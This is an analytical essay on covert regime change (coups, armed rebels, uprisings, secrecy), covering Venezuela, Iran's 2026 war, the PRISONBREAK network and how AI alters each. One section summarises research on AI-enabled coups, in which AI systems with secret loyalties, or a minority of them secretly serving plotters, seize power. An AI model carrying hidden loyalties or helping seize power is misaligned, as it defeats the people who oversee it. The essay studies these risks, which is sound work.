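Mobutu's coup is the better evidence that belief can decide whether one succeeds. He commanded few reliable soldiers, fought no battle and took power largely by announcing that he had done so. His post made the announcement plausible, which fits Albrecht and colleagues' figures for insiders. But the United Nations had just provided $1 million for soldiers' wages, which Mobutu helped to hand out, and its closure of the airports kept his most likely opponents away. Nobody can say whether the announcement would have worked without the pay. Devlin contributed money and a promise from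 a powerful government, and neither needed more persuasive wording.

### How rulers protect themselves

Many rulers who came to power by coup try to prevent another. They divide their forces so that a presidential guard, a secret police and a regular army watch each other, and they fill important posts with relatives or people from their own ethnic or religious group. Scholars call this coup-proofing. Some rulers kill the officers they distrust. Idi Amin murdered an estimated two-thirds of the Ugandan army, according to The Forking Paths' *How Tyrants Fall*.

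Dividing the forces deters coups because a colonel can never be confident that other units will join. Promoting relatives gives officers a stake in keeping the president in power, since a general who is the president's cousin would lose everything under a successor. Better intelligence might make it possible to get around the divided forces, but it would not change what the president's relatives stand to lose.

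Coup-proofing weakens armies, because rulers promote officers for loyalty over skill, and it can provoke the coups it is meant to prevent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) lists the dismissal of powerful officers and the narrowing of a ruler's circle among the warning signs of a coup. An intervener with good information could look for officers the ruler has just humiliated.

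American-backed coups succeeded more often against democracies (six of seven) than against authoritarian governments (three of six). O'Rourke argues that this was because American agents could move freely outside the Soviet bloc, covert tactics are easier to hide in democracies, and elected leaders often neglect to protect themselves against coups. Among dictatorships, the United States tried coups only against military regimes and personal rulers, never against single-party states, where the party usually keeps better control of its generals.

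The comparison rests on thirteen cases. If one coup in each group had ended differently, the success rates would have been 71 and 67 percent. The comparison also does not show that established democracies are vulnerable. Davidson told Filan that military coups are very rare in them, partly because the same mechanism works in the government's favour when soldiers expect one another to obey the law.

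### Venezuela, 2019 to 2026

Venezuela is a hard place to stage a coup. *Coups and regimes*, a manuscript that uses Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne's data, counts 13 attempts there since 1950 and no successes. The count apparently leaves out the military revolt that drove Marcos Pérez Jiménez abroad in 1958. Hugo Chávez led one of the failed coups in 1992, was elected president in 1998 and survived another in 2002. He and his successor, Nicolás Maduro, gave officers control of state companies and ports and let Cuban advisers help watch the army.

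In January 2019 the United States recognised Venezuela's opposition leader, Juan Guaidó, as president. It began openly urging the armed forces to abandon Nicolás Maduro and offered to lift sanctions on officers who did. At dawn on 30 April Guaidó appeared in a video outside a Caracas air base with a few dozen soldiers and called on the rest to join him. John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, said publicly that the defence minister, the chief judge and the head of the presidential guard had all promised to help remove Maduro.

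None of the commanders whose support the attempt claimed turned against Maduro, although the head of the intelligence service did. Venezuela's defence minister, Vladimir Padrino, declared the armed forces loyal within hours, and the commanders were free to contradict the plotters' broadcast on television. Washington had said that all options were on the table, but Venezuelan officers evidently did not fear an invasion as Guatemalan officers had in 1954. Many also faced prosecution or the loss of their businesses if Maduro fell, and an American promise about sanctions did not protect them from either.

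On 3 January 2026 the United States stopped trying to persuade Venezuelan officers and used force. It bombed sites around Caracas, and special operations troops seized Maduro and his wife and flew them to New York to face drug charges. Cuba said that 32 of its citizens died in the raid. The army did not split, and it recognised the vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, as acting leader. The raid removed the president without turning the officers around him, and because it was an open use of force, it is not evidence that covert methods work.

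AI may have played some part in the Venezuela raid. On 13 February the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the military had used Anthropic's model Claude in the raid through the data company Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026). Anthropic would not say whether Claude had been used in any specific operation. *The Cost of Conscience* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) cites an Axios report that Anthropic had asked Palantir about the raid.

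Claude's role in the raid is unclear. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026) mentions AI-enabled targeting for the bombing, which goes further than the other accounts. Nobody has reported that the military used Claude to approach Venezuelan officers. If the Small Wars Journal account is right, AI helped in a kind of operation in which the United States already had an overwhelming advantage.

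### False reports of coups

If a coup succeeds when officers think it has, a convincing fake might start one from nothing. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that false stories, spread further by AI, can strengthen plotters within hours, and that Russian networks helped to "prime and promote" recent coups in West Africa. Several fakes and rumours have now had a public test:

- Ukraine, March 2022. Hackers put a fake video on a Ukrainian news site in which President Volodymyr Zelensky told his soldiers to lay down their arms. Officials had warned of such a video two weeks earlier, and Zelensky answered it almost at once. There is no report of a unit that surrendered because of it.
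- Ivory Coast, May 2025. Posts on several platforms said that soldiers had overthrown President Alassane Ouattara. The government denied it, and no troops moved.
- France, December 2025. An AI-generated news bulletin about a coup in Paris drew more than ten million views. President Emmanuel Macron said that an African head of state had written to ask what was happening. French officers had no need to ask.

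Distant viewers were fooled more easily than the soldiers who would have had to act. An officer can ring the next barracks.

The case with the most serious consequences involved a video that was probably real. Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, had been ill abroad for months when he appeared in a New Year address for 2019, looking stiff, and opponents called it a deepfake. A week later a group of junior soldiers led by a lieutenant seized the state radio station, said that the address had deepened doubts about Bongo's fitness, and called for an uprising. Loyal forces put down the coup attempt within hours. Bongo fell in August 2023, when General Brice Oligui Nguema, the commander of his own guard, put him under house arrest. Doubts about the video may have encouraged the soldiers in 2019, but the coup succeeded only when a senior officer inside the palace led it.

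Governments can also respond much faster than they could in 1954. In Turkey in July 2016, the plotters held the state broadcaster, CNN Türk and a newspaper, but they failed to catch President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who addressed the country through a mobile phone. Crowds surrounded the tanks and the opposition parties condemned the coup. Singh had argued that civilians rarely matter once a coup begins, and Orbach thinks Turkey should make him reconsider. In Benin in 2025, President Patrice Talon also escaped capture. Loyal troops held the main institutions, Nigeria bombed the plotters' positions at Talon's request, and the coup collapsed within hours.

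AI changes these cases less than it first appears to, because plotters still need soldiers to cut the president off. They could use AI to imitate a president who has been captured or cannot be found, but if the president is free, the first live appearance would expose the fake.

Frequent fakes would also make true announcements less believable. Suppose an officer thinks, on a tense day, that there is a 5 percent chance a winning coup is under way. Suppose also that 90 percent of winning coups produce a report, and that false reports appear on 10 percent of tense days without a coup. Hearing a report then raises the officer's estimate to about 32 percent. If AI makes false reports appear on half of the tense days without a coup, the same report raises it to only about 9 percent. A sponsor who often used fakes would therefore weaken the method that Singh's plotters relied on. But a government's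 denials would become less believable too, as Bongo found.

### Private approaches to officers

An intervener could skip the public and have a model talk to officers one at a time. The persuasion experiments suggest that some would shift their opinions, but Singh's theory gives a reason to expect little from this. The officers' opinions mattered less than their expectations of each other, and an officer who gets a private message doesn't learn what the others have heard. By contrast, officers listening to a radio broadcast know that the others are hearing it too.

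The sponsor could claim that other officers have agreed. Davidson describes a common tactic in which plotters gather the senior commanders and announce that everyone present supports the coup, and nobody dares to object. The tactic depends on the commanders seeing each other stay silent. A chatbot that makes the same claim over an encrypted line gives an officer no such evidence, and the officer may suspect a trap.

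Impersonation could help plotters win over officers, who may trust a familiar voice. In mid-2025 someone used an AI imitation of Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, to contact three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. American officials called the attempts unsophisticated and unsuccessful. Later attempts will be better, but a general who joins a coup risks execution, and so has more reason to check who is calling than a minister who is only asked to return a call.

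AI might help more by identifying discontented officers for human agents to approach, but the government can use it to find them too.

### Machines in place of soldiers

All of this assumes that a ruler needs officers, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could end that need. Today even dictators depend on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the state, and those people can refuse. The paper considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. A leader could staff an army and a government with these systems and have them obey one person. Someone who built or supplied the systems could also give them secret loyalties, or a few officials could keep the strongest systems for themselves.

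In the interview with Filan, Davidson added that 10 percent of the machines would be enough if they secretly served the plotters and the other 90 percent were set to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. He also said plotters would no longer need the rest of society to cooperate. Ghana's soldiers once handed power back because too many people were unhappy with how they governed, but plotters would not need to win over automated staff.

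Automating a country's armed forces could make foreign-backed coups either harder or easier. If a president's guard consists of machines with sound software, the CIA has no discontented colonel to recruit and nobody else to persuade. But a state that supplied its neighbour's automated forces, or hacked into them, might replace the government without recruiting a single officer, and coup-proofing measures designed to control people would not protect that government.

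Most objections concern how soon AI could replace soldiers and how completely. No army has replaced its soldiers, and one that replaced some of them would still depend on the loyalty of technicians, suppliers and programmers, though there would be fewer of them. Governments can buy from several independent providers, test systems for hidden loyalties and require them to refuse illegal orders, safeguards that Davidson discusses alone or with colleagues. A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that whoever took power this way would have to trust the AI to hand it over, with few humans left to stop it if it did not.

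## Armed dissidents and popular uprisings

An intervener without a well-placed officer to lead a coup can try to bring a government down by arming dissidents or calling crowds into the streets. Support for armed dissidents succeeded in 4 of 35 uses, the worst record of any tactic the United States used often in the Cold War. AI makes propaganda, fake crowds and analysis of the target country easier to produce, but that would improve the record only if rebels were losing because they lacked these things.

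### Too weak to win and too big to hide

Arming dissidents covertly is difficult partly because the groups that need the help are mostly weak. An opposition that can win an election, or that has allies among the generals, has an easier way to power than war. The groups that ask a foreign state for rifles mostly have neither advantage, and their government has often defeated them before. To give them a real chance, the sponsor must also supply camps, instructors, vehicles, pay and usually some protection from aircraft. A few crates can cross a border at night, but supplies for ten thousand fighters need a neighbouring state's ports and roads, where thousands of people will see them.

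The Bay of Pigs force had 1,400 men, too many to keep secret and far too few to beat Castro's army. A larger force would have had a better chance of winning but would have been even harder to hide. A sponsor that chose secrecy to avoid a wider war also has a strong reason to give less help than the force needs to win. These constraints are mostly structural, so better information or persuasion would do little to remove them.

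AI could loosen this constraint by letting each lorry carry more firepower. In June 2025 Ukraine hid 117 small drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and damaged bombers on their airfields. In the same month, according to ProPublica, teams that the Mossad had recruited in Iran and neighbouring countries prepared to attack Iranian air defences from inside the country, in an operation the agency had planned for more than a year. Both operations were raids on fixed targets, and neither attacker tried to hold a town. Drones that steer themselves would still give a small band of rebels more firepower than any such group has had before, but the government they are fighting can buy the same drones and does not have to hide them.

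### Afghanistan and Syria

The American effort in Afghanistan in the 1980s had nearly everything that such operations usually lack. Large parts of the country were already in revolt when the CIA began sending help in 1979. Pakistan let the rebels shelter on its territory, and its intelligence service handed out the weapons. The United States spent more than $6.6 billion, and Saudi Arabia matched much of it. At first the CIA bought Soviet-designed arms from countries such as Egypt and China, so that captured weapons would not be evidence of American involvement. It gave up this pretence in 1986, when it began supplying American Stinger anti-aircraft missiles.

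O'Rourke places Afghanistan in a second wave of operations against the Soviet bloc. After the failures in Eastern Europe, American leaders mostly avoided Soviet bloc targets until the last decade of the Cold War, when weaknesses in the Soviet system gave them an opening. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. The rebels then attacked the city of Jalalabad, and the government's army drove them back. The government held Kabul for three more years, until the Soviet Union collapsed and its aid stopped. The rebels had the support of the largest programme of its kind, a willing neighbour and a population in armed revolt, but they could not take the capital while the Soviet Union was paying for its defence.

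O'Rourke dates American intervention in Syria from 2012, when CIA officers were helping to decide which rebels should get weapons from Turkey and the Gulf states. The CIA ran its own training and arms programme from 2013 to 2017. The Washington Post reported in 2015 that the programme cost nearly $1 billion a year and had trained and equipped almost 10,000 fighters, but when it closed the New York Times put its total cost at just over $1 billion. American spending in Afghanistan averaged about $660 million a year, though a dollar bought more then. If the Post was right, much lower American funding does not explain why the Syrian rebels lost.

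The Syrian opposition was also split into hundreds of armed groups, and many of the strongest were Islamists whom Washington would not arm. In early 2015, rebels with American anti-tank missiles took ground in the north-west alongside those Islamists. That September, the Russian air force entered the war to save Assad. The United States had given anti-aircraft missiles to Afghan rebels, but it refused to send them to Syria because terrorists might have got hold of them and shot down airliners. If American forces had attacked Russian aircraft themselves, they would have risked a much larger war.

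Better information would have helped with one of these problems, the loss of weapons. Some reached the Nusra Front, al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, and Jordanian intelligence officers stole others and sold them. Software that matched weapons in battlefield videos to delivery records could have shown the CIA which groups were losing or selling them. Washington might then have trusted more groups and sent more arms, but those groups would still have faced the Russian air force.

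Assad fell in December 2024, seven years after the programme ended, to an offensive that took less than two weeks. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which led it, had spent years governing a province on the Turkish border and building an army there. Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had badly damaged Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for Assad. Israeli planners saw Assad's fall as a model.

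### The plan against Iran's government

On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States began an air war against Iran. Most of the war was open, so it is not a test of covert action alone. But the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had a secret plan to replace the Iranian government during the war. Most public information about the plan comes from officials who want to shift the blame to others.

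The fullest account is an article by two Israeli journalists, Nahum Barnea and Ronen Bergman, which the Israeli military censor cleared. *The Decisive Victory That Never Was* (Crooke, 2026) gives an edited translation. When Ehud Olmert was prime minister, between 2006 and 2009, the Mossad first considered killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and installing a secretly recruited insider. Other intelligence chiefs objected, and the idea lapsed until Benjamin Netanyahu revived it. David Barnea, who became head of the Mossad in 2021, turned influence operations on the Iranian public from a sideline into a central part of its work.

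The planners were preparing for a war in June 2026. In January, tens of thousands of Iranians protested unprompted, and the security forces killed an estimated 7,000 to 8,000 people. Trump promised that help was coming, and the two governments moved the war up to February.

Air strikes were to kill Iran's leaders in the first hundred hours. After that the plan had three parts:

- Kurdish fighters would cross from Iraq into Iran's Kurdish region, gather recruits and march on Tehran.
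- Trump would call Iranians onto the streets, the Mossad's influence networks would urge them on, and aircraft would strike the Basij, the militia that usually breaks up protests.
- A new leadership would take over. Its figurehead was to be Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, the hardline president of Iran from 2005 to 2013.

Planners hoped that a first wave of about 15,000 Kurds would grow to between 150,000 and 200,000, according to *Gofman, Barnea, Ahmadenijad, Khamenei*, an opinion column in Israel National News. Noon Post collected estimates of 4,000 to 10,000 for the Iranian Kurdish forces already in Iraq, too few for the planned first wave. Even with a full first wave, reaching the lower target would have meant recruiting about 135,000 more people during the march and finding weapons for them on the way. That is about one in sixty of Iran's roughly eight million Kurds, including children and the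 elderly.

The planners understood that other Iranians would fear a break-up of the country, so they asked the Kurds to fly the old Iranian flag with its lion and sun instead of Kurdish colours. Israel Hayom's *Israeli assessment* (2026) adds that the five Kurdish parties, which did not speak to one another, had to promise not to loot, murder or threaten Iran's territorial integrity.

### How the plan came apart

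The air strikes killed Khamenei and many other senior figures. Trump and Netanyahu told Iranians to rise up, but they stayed indoors. Bombs were falling, and the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the Islamic Republic, were ready to shoot anyone who came out. Khamenei's son soon succeeded him.

Reuters reporters who spent eight weeks in Iraq's Kurdish region counted at least 20 American and Israeli air strikes on Iran's Kurdish areas in the first few days of the war, hitting at least 12 garrisons, police stations and border posts, according to Aaj News' *Trump's mixed messages and Iran's bombs kept Kurds out of the war* (2026). On 4 March Fox News said that Kurdish militias had crossed the border. Journalists in three Iranian border provinces found no sign of it, and a senior Kurdish official denied it, according to The Algemeiner's *Trump Seeks Kurdish Allies Against Tehran, but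 Analysts Say Plan Is Risky* (2026). On 5 March Trump told Reuters that a Kurdish attack would be "wonderful". Two days later he said, "I don't want the Kurds going in," according to Mijares Torres's *Trump says he ruled out having Kurdish forces join Iran war* (2026).

Israeli accounts attribute that reversal to a phone call from President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey, who feared that a Kurdish victory in Iran would encourage Turkey's own Kurds. Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Why Did the Plan to Bring Iran’s Kurds into the War Collapse* notes that neither president has disclosed what they said. But Turkey's foreign minister was making the same case to American lawmakers, and Tamir Hayman, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, has also blamed Erdoğan on the record. According to The Jerusalem Post, Hayman told an American broadcaster that the Kurdish invasion was the central step,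 meant to set off everything else.

Every account agrees that by the ceasefire of 7 April, no Kurdish offensive or large protest had taken place and the Islamic Republic was still in power.

### Where the accounts conflict

Accounts disagree about almost everything that happened behind the scenes:

- When the veto came. Barnea and Bergman put it on the fourth day of the war, hours before the crossing. Israel Hayom says that Erdoğan rang after the Fox report, which came on the fifth day. Prifti (2026), in *To «μπλόκο» του Ερντογάν στο μυστικό σχέδιο Ισραήλ και ΗΠΑ για ανατροπή*, has the operation ready for 18 March and waiting only for Trump's approval, eleven days after he had ruled it out in public.
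- Who armed the Kurds. Trump said that the United States had sent guns for Iranian protesters weeks before the war and that the Kurds kept them, according to Middle East Eye's *US was arming Iranian dissidents through Kurds while negotiating with Tehran* (2026). Commanders of the two largest militias told Reuters that they had received no American arms. Freiberg (2026), in *Mossad reportedly gave Kurds arms seized from Hamas, Hezbollah*, passes on Israeli reports that cite no sources. Middle East Institute's *Why Iran’s militant Kurds stayed out of the US-Iran war* (2026) describes a little American money and a promise of more weapons later.
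- What the CIA thought. In Barnea and Bergman's account, CIA director John Ratcliffe called the plan a farce on 12 February, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio used a ruder word. Former Israeli officials quoted in SpyTalk's *Israelis Offer New Details on Joint Regime-Change Strategy* insist that the CIA reviewed nearly every idea from the start and offered counterproposals.
- What happened to Ahmadinejad. The New York Times reported that the Mossad collected him during an attack around his home and that he walked away, unhappy with the war. The Israeli journalist Yossi Melman says that the strike, meant to kill only his guards, wounded him and ended the plan, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Yossi Melman on Israeli Intelligence* (2026). Ahmadinejad's office calls the whole story false.

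Some of these accounts may be compatible. The Kurds may have known that an attack was coming without knowing their part in it. The Middle East Institute reports that some factions expected a "go" order within 72 hours, but the commanders Reuters interviewed said that nobody had told them of a specific plan. The 18 March date may belong to a second attempt. The Israeli journalist Nadav Eyal says in the Hebrew original of his article, *החלומות הגבוהים* (איל, 2026), that Netanyahu pushed for an improvised plan after the American veto.

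### The Mossad and the army

The Mossad wanted to bring down Iran's government. The Israeli army wanted to destroy or remove the country's enriched uranium, and it described its political aim more cautiously, as creating the conditions for a change of government. According to Israel Hayom, if each had been given one last operation, the army would have gone for the uranium, and the Mossad would probably have bombed power stations and refineries, expecting darkness and hunger to overcome people's fear.

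Callahan reports in Israel Today that army intelligence thought the Kurdish plan was unrealistic. Ministers and Mossad officials now say the army supported it, while the army says it set out the risks, including that a failed attempt would push Iran to build a bomb. According to the English version of *Kurds, Ahmadinejad and a march on Tehran* (Eyal, 2026), the Mossad told the cabinet that regime change would take "one to three years", but one minister came away expecting something "rapid and sweeping". If that is how the briefing went, the forecast was more cautious than the decision it supported, and a more accurate forecast might not have changed the vote.

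In August Roman Gofman, who had taken over the Mossad in June, removed the heads of its intelligence directorate and its Iran division, who had both helped to design the plan. Malekafzali (2026), in *The Mossad Suffers a Crushing Defeat Entirely of Its Own Making*, treats the removals as punishment for failure and compares them with those that followed a botched assassination in 1997. But security sources told Israeli television that the two had clashed with Gofman from the outset, were leaving by mutual agreement as part of a reorganisation, and would probably take other jobs in the agency (Levaton, 2026, *Mossad head reportedly removes 2 senior officials behind failed Iran regime-change plan*). The removals alone therefore do not show that the Mossad has accepted that the plan was bad.

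### What better information could have changed

| Obstacle | Would better information or persuasion have removed it? |
|---|---|
| The Kurdish force was far smaller than the plan required | No |
| Turkey opposed a Kurdish victory, and Trump listened | Probably not, because Turkey had understood its interests correctly |
| Iran and the press learned of the plan early | Partly, but thousands of fighters in several parties had to know something |
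| Kurds doubted American promises | No, because they had good reason to |
| Iranians feared the security forces | Mostly not |
| Ahmadinejad had little support among those with power | Yes, by leading planners to someone else or to nobody |

The Kurds' doubts had recent as well as historical causes. In January an American envoy said that the role of Syria's Kurdish-led forces, Washington's partners against the Islamic State, had "largely expired". The approach to Iran's Kurds came only 44 days later, according to Responsible Statecraft. They would have remembered this however eloquent the promise.

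The choice of Ahmadinejad is the clearest informational failure. Analysts told the German broadcaster DW (*Iran*, 2026) that he had been cut off from the supreme leader's office and the Revolutionary Guards since about 2010. Kuperwasser, a former head of research in Israeli military intelligence, argues in *What the Mossad’s Ahmadinejad Bet got right -- and wrong* (2026) that he was the wrong choice. Close analysis of Iranian politics by a model could have produced the same warning. But the model could not have supplied a better candidate unless one was willing, and the commanders of the Guards, whose support mattered most, had the most to lose.

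Radio Farda's *جزئیات تازه از طرح تغییر رژیم ایران* reports that some insiders still say the plan might have worked without the American veto. It is hard to see how the Kurdish advance would have led to an uprising in the cities. The planners expected the advance to give the crowds courage, but the Kurdish commanders told Reuters that invading was too risky unless an uprising had already begun. Each group was waiting for the other, as colonels in a coup wait to see what their colleagues will do. A sponsor could have told each side that the other was about to move, but both could see for themselves whether that was true, and a side that acted on a false assurance would have been killed fighting alone.

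Gareth Stansfield, an academic at Exeter University, told Reuters that the exiles were too few to hold much territory, but that with outside support they might have taken enough for a wider Iranian opposition to gather there. This more modest idea is closer to how Hayat Tahrir al-Sham began in Syria, where the process took years.

### PRISONBREAK

The Mossad's influence campaign against Iran is one of the most ambitious on record, but very little of it is public. The best-documented operation that may belong to it is PRISONBREAK, a network named by researchers at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies digital threats. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) traced more than 50 accounts on X that posed as ordinary Iranians and urged others to revolt. The operators created nearly all of the accounts in 2023, but 99.5 percent of the posts date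 from January 2025 or later.

On 23 June 2025, during an earlier twelve-day war, Israeli aircraft bombed Evin prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. Iranian authorities said that 80 people died. The strikes lasted from about 11:17 until 12:18. At 12:05 a PRISONBREAK account posted a fake, AI-generated video of the explosion at the prison gate, a minute before the first genuine footage that the researchers could find. Several international news outlets republished the fake as real before the BBC's Persian service identified it as a fabrication.

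At 12:36 the accounts began telling people in Tehran that the area was safe and that they should go to the prison and free the inmates. Almost nobody saw these posts, except for one with a professionally edited video, which got 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes. No crowd came, and that afternoon security forces surrounded the prison and moved the prisoners elsewhere.

That result is unsurprising, because few of the people who saw the fake could have acted on it. Even if a quarter of the 46,000 views came from different people in Tehran, which is generous, and one in a hundred of them set out, only about 115 people would have arrived at a bombed prison as armed units took control of it. The fake fooled journalists abroad because they could not check it quickly and wanted pictures. But a person deciding whether to walk towards a prison under attack needed evidence that thousands of others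 were going too.

The network tried to supply that evidence as well. In the days before the strike it urged people to shout "Death to Khamenei" from their balconies at eight each evening, an established form of protest in Iran. It posted at least nine videos of neighbourhoods supposedly doing so, each with 20,000 to 60,000 views. The operators reused older footage for some and added crowd noise to others. This made sense if Kuran is right that people join a protest once they think enough others have. But the claim that people were shouting was unusually easy to check, since anyone in Tehran could open a window at eight and listen.

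Other material did worse. An AI video of three well-known Iranian singers calling for revolution had 466 views on YouTube two months after it was posted. One singer's neck tattoo appeared and disappeared during the video. Fittarelli and colleagues judge that the Israeli government or a contractor working closely with it most likely ran the network, because the accounts seemed to know about the strike beforehand. They consider American involvement possible but less likely, and say they cannot settle the question.

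PRISONBREAK was a small network and a poor one in places, so its failure is weak evidence of what a larger and better campaign could do. The war of 2026 is a rougher test of that, because the Mossad had by then spent years on influence operations. Very large numbers of Iranians had protested in January without its help, so they did not need persuading to dislike their government. But they did not turn out in such numbers during the war, which began weeks after the security forces had killed thousands. Officials quoted in Ynet's *Ambitious Mossad plan to spark Iran uprising seems to fall short* said this was because people feared those forces.

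### What the target government can do with AI

During the war, Iran's government used the country's communications network against its own population. Residents of the Kurdish areas told Reuters that the intelligence services first sent text messages warning people not to work with foreign "mercenaries", then messages telling people who had visited foreign websites that they were being watched. The government cut off nearly all internet access. By late March, vehicles with scanners were driving through towns looking for contraband satellite connections, and raids on houses followed. In Iraq, informers told the Guards where the exiles lived, and at least 388 drones and missiles struck the Kurdish region there by the end of March.

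None of this needed AI, and Reuters does not mention its use. AI mainly removes the labour from such work. East Germany's secret police needed a huge staff and a network of informants. Facial recognition can match faces on street cameras to identity card photographs, giving the police a list of names the morning after a protest. Language models can read millions of private messages and pick out those in which people arrange to meet. United Nations investigators reported in 2025 that Iran was already using facial recognition and drones to find women who broke its dress code.

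In Kuran's example of ten citizens, nine end up protesting because one had a bad day. The example shows why a modest amount of surveillance could matter a great deal. If the risk of identification raises every threshold by ten points, the first citizen stays home and nobody else follows. The police would get the same result by arresting the first citizen the day before. They could therefore prevent a protest without frightening the whole country if they can reliably find the few people willing to go first.

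Evidence from real countries points the same way. *The Digital Dictators* (Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, 2020) found that dictatorships that increased digital repression (censorship, online surveillance, shutdowns) between 2000 and 2017 faced fewer protests afterwards. Of the 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year, 37 collapsed, and the survivors had used more digital repression on average. A large qualification is that a government able to run a censorship system usually also has money and a competent police force, which would help it survive anyway.

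Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, came closer to isolating the effect of the technology. They matched Chinese government purchasing contracts to records of local unrest. Unrest led local authorities to buy more facial recognition, so a simple comparison would make the cameras look useless or even harmful. The researchers therefore used changes in the weather, which officials cannot control, because people protest less when it is bad. Good weather for protest produced less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology than elsewhere. The finding is about mostly local disputes in a country with an unusually strong state, so it does not show that cameras would stop a national uprising.

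Internet shutdowns are less precise, and the evidence that they suppress protest is weaker. Hassanpour (2014), in *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest*, found that when Egypt's government cut internet and mobile service on 28 January 2011, protests in Cairo spread from the central square to many other parts of the city. People who could no longer follow events from home had to go outside to learn what was happening. Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo (2020), in *Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness*, found that protests in African countries often continued during shutdowns. Governments tend to cut the network when they already expect unrest, which makes shutdowns look less effective than they are. AI might let a government block only the messages it fears and leave the rest of the network running.

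### Tools that help organisers

Communication technology has also helped protesters. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) examines the Russian protests of 2011. VK, a Russian social network, had spread early in the home towns of people who happened to study alongside its founder, so its reach was partly a matter of luck. A 10 percent increase in the number of VK users raised the probability of a protest in a city by 4.6 percent and the number of protesters by 19 percent. The researchers found that VK increased protest by making it easier for people to act together, and found no sign that it did so by spreading criticism of the government.

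AI is best at producing criticism, but criticism was not what brought people out to protest in Russia. A secure way for neighbours to learn who else is going would be more useful, but it is much harder for a foreign sponsor to provide because the neighbours have to trust it. An organiser could run a language model on a laptop, outside the control of any company or censor, to draft leaflets, translate advice for minorities or check whether a video is fake. Each of these uses saves time for people who are already organising.

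The most useful aid to dissidents inside Iran during the war was Starlink satellite internet terminals, which Kurdish militants had smuggled in before it began. Activists used them to report the movements of the Guards, and sometimes a contact inside Iran warned the fighters in Iraq of an incoming missile just in time for them to scatter. Before the war, the militia PAK paid smugglers and border guards $300 for each fighter they brought across, but after the Guards reinforced the border, it could not get anyone through even for $500.

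## Secrecy and exposure

Part of the Mossad's plan for Iran leaked because thousands of Kurdish fighters in several parties had to know something about it. Most sponsors of covert regime change face the same problem, because help large enough to change who governs a country usually involves so many people, payments and shipments that the target government notices.

### Size and secrecy

O'Rourke argues that operations are hard to keep secret because everyone who joins one learns something about it, and some of them will have interests of their own or weaknesses that a hostile service can use for blackmail. While the United States was trying to topple President Sukarno of Indonesia in the 1950s, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained that beyond a certain point it was very hard to do more "without showing your hand". Richard Bissell, who ran the Bay of Pigs operation, later conceded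 that if Washington was sure to be blamed anyway, it had made no sense to weaken the landing to keep its role secret.

Secrecy also makes plans worse. Officials spoke in euphemisms to protect the president, so their subordinates, and then the foreign agents, had to guess what Washington wanted. Few people reviewed the plans. In 1973 and 1974 the 40 Committee, a small group of senior officials who approved covert action, authorised more than forty operations without meeting in person. Letting a language model review plans in secret would not help officials who avoid criticism on purpose, as Henry Kissinger may have done by telephoning the committee's members one at a time.

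People in the target state accused the United States of involvement in more than 70 percent of O'Rourke's cases, about 45 of the 64. This may overstate how many operations were detected, because some accusers may have been guessing. Many people blamed the CIA for coups in which it took no active part, such as the one in Greece in 1967. Some detected operations may also be missing from the count, because governments that discover an operation do not always say so. The Soviet Union shot down thirteen American reconnaissance planes between 1950 and 1964 but publicised only one, flown by Francis Gary Powers in 1960.

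O'Rourke gives several reasons why a government might stay silent about a covert operation it has discovered. Moscow did not mention CIA support for Ukrainian nationalists because that would have meant admitting how large the resistance was. North Vietnam placed many spies and double agents in an American operation in the early 1960s, and learned more by letting it continue. A government may also fear that its own public would demand retaliation. A sponsor that hears no accusation therefore can't tell whether its operation is still secret.

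### The odds of penetration

Herbert Weisshart, a CIA officer who worked on operations against the Soviet Union, China and North Vietnam, estimated a 50 percent chance that security forces had penetrated an anti-Soviet cell of ten people. This is one officer's judgement about unusually watchful opponents, but it allows a rough calculation of how the risk of penetration grows with the size of a cell.

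Suppose that each member has the same chance *p* of being an informer, and that one member's risk does not affect another's. A cell of *n* people is clean only if every member is, which has a probability of (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of penetration is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For ten people and a 50 percent chance, *p* comes to about 6.7 percent.

| People in the cell | Risk per person | Chance of penetration |
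|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.7% | 19% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 29% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 50% |
| 20 | 6.7% | 75% |
| 5 | 13.4% | 51% |

If AI took over the translation, accounts and false identities and so cut the staff from ten to five, the chance of penetration would fall from 50 to 29 percent. But if the target's security service also used AI, and better surveillance doubled the risk per person, an operation with five people would be about as likely to be penetrated as one with ten was before (last row). Roughly speaking, the sponsor gains only if the staff shrinks by a larger factor than the risk per person grows.

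The assumption that the risks are independent is the weakest part of the calculation. Members of a resistance cell tend to recruit their friends, or to come from the same exile party. If the security service controls the person who recruited them, a small cell is no safer than a large one. Suppose the 50 percent chance of penetration includes a 30 percent chance that the recruiter works for the other side, and the rest comes from the members' separate risks. Halving the staff then lowers the chance of penetration only to 41 percent, because the risk from the recruiter remains.

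Members who carry a radio or meet strangers are also in more danger than those who keep the accounts, and AI can replace the accountants much more easily. In the extreme case, the five people in the field carry all the risk, so replacing the other five with AI leaves the chance of penetration at 50 percent. The formula also gives only the chance of at least one informer, and one may be enough to ruin everyone else. In Albania the security service used a single captured radio operator to lure in more agents.

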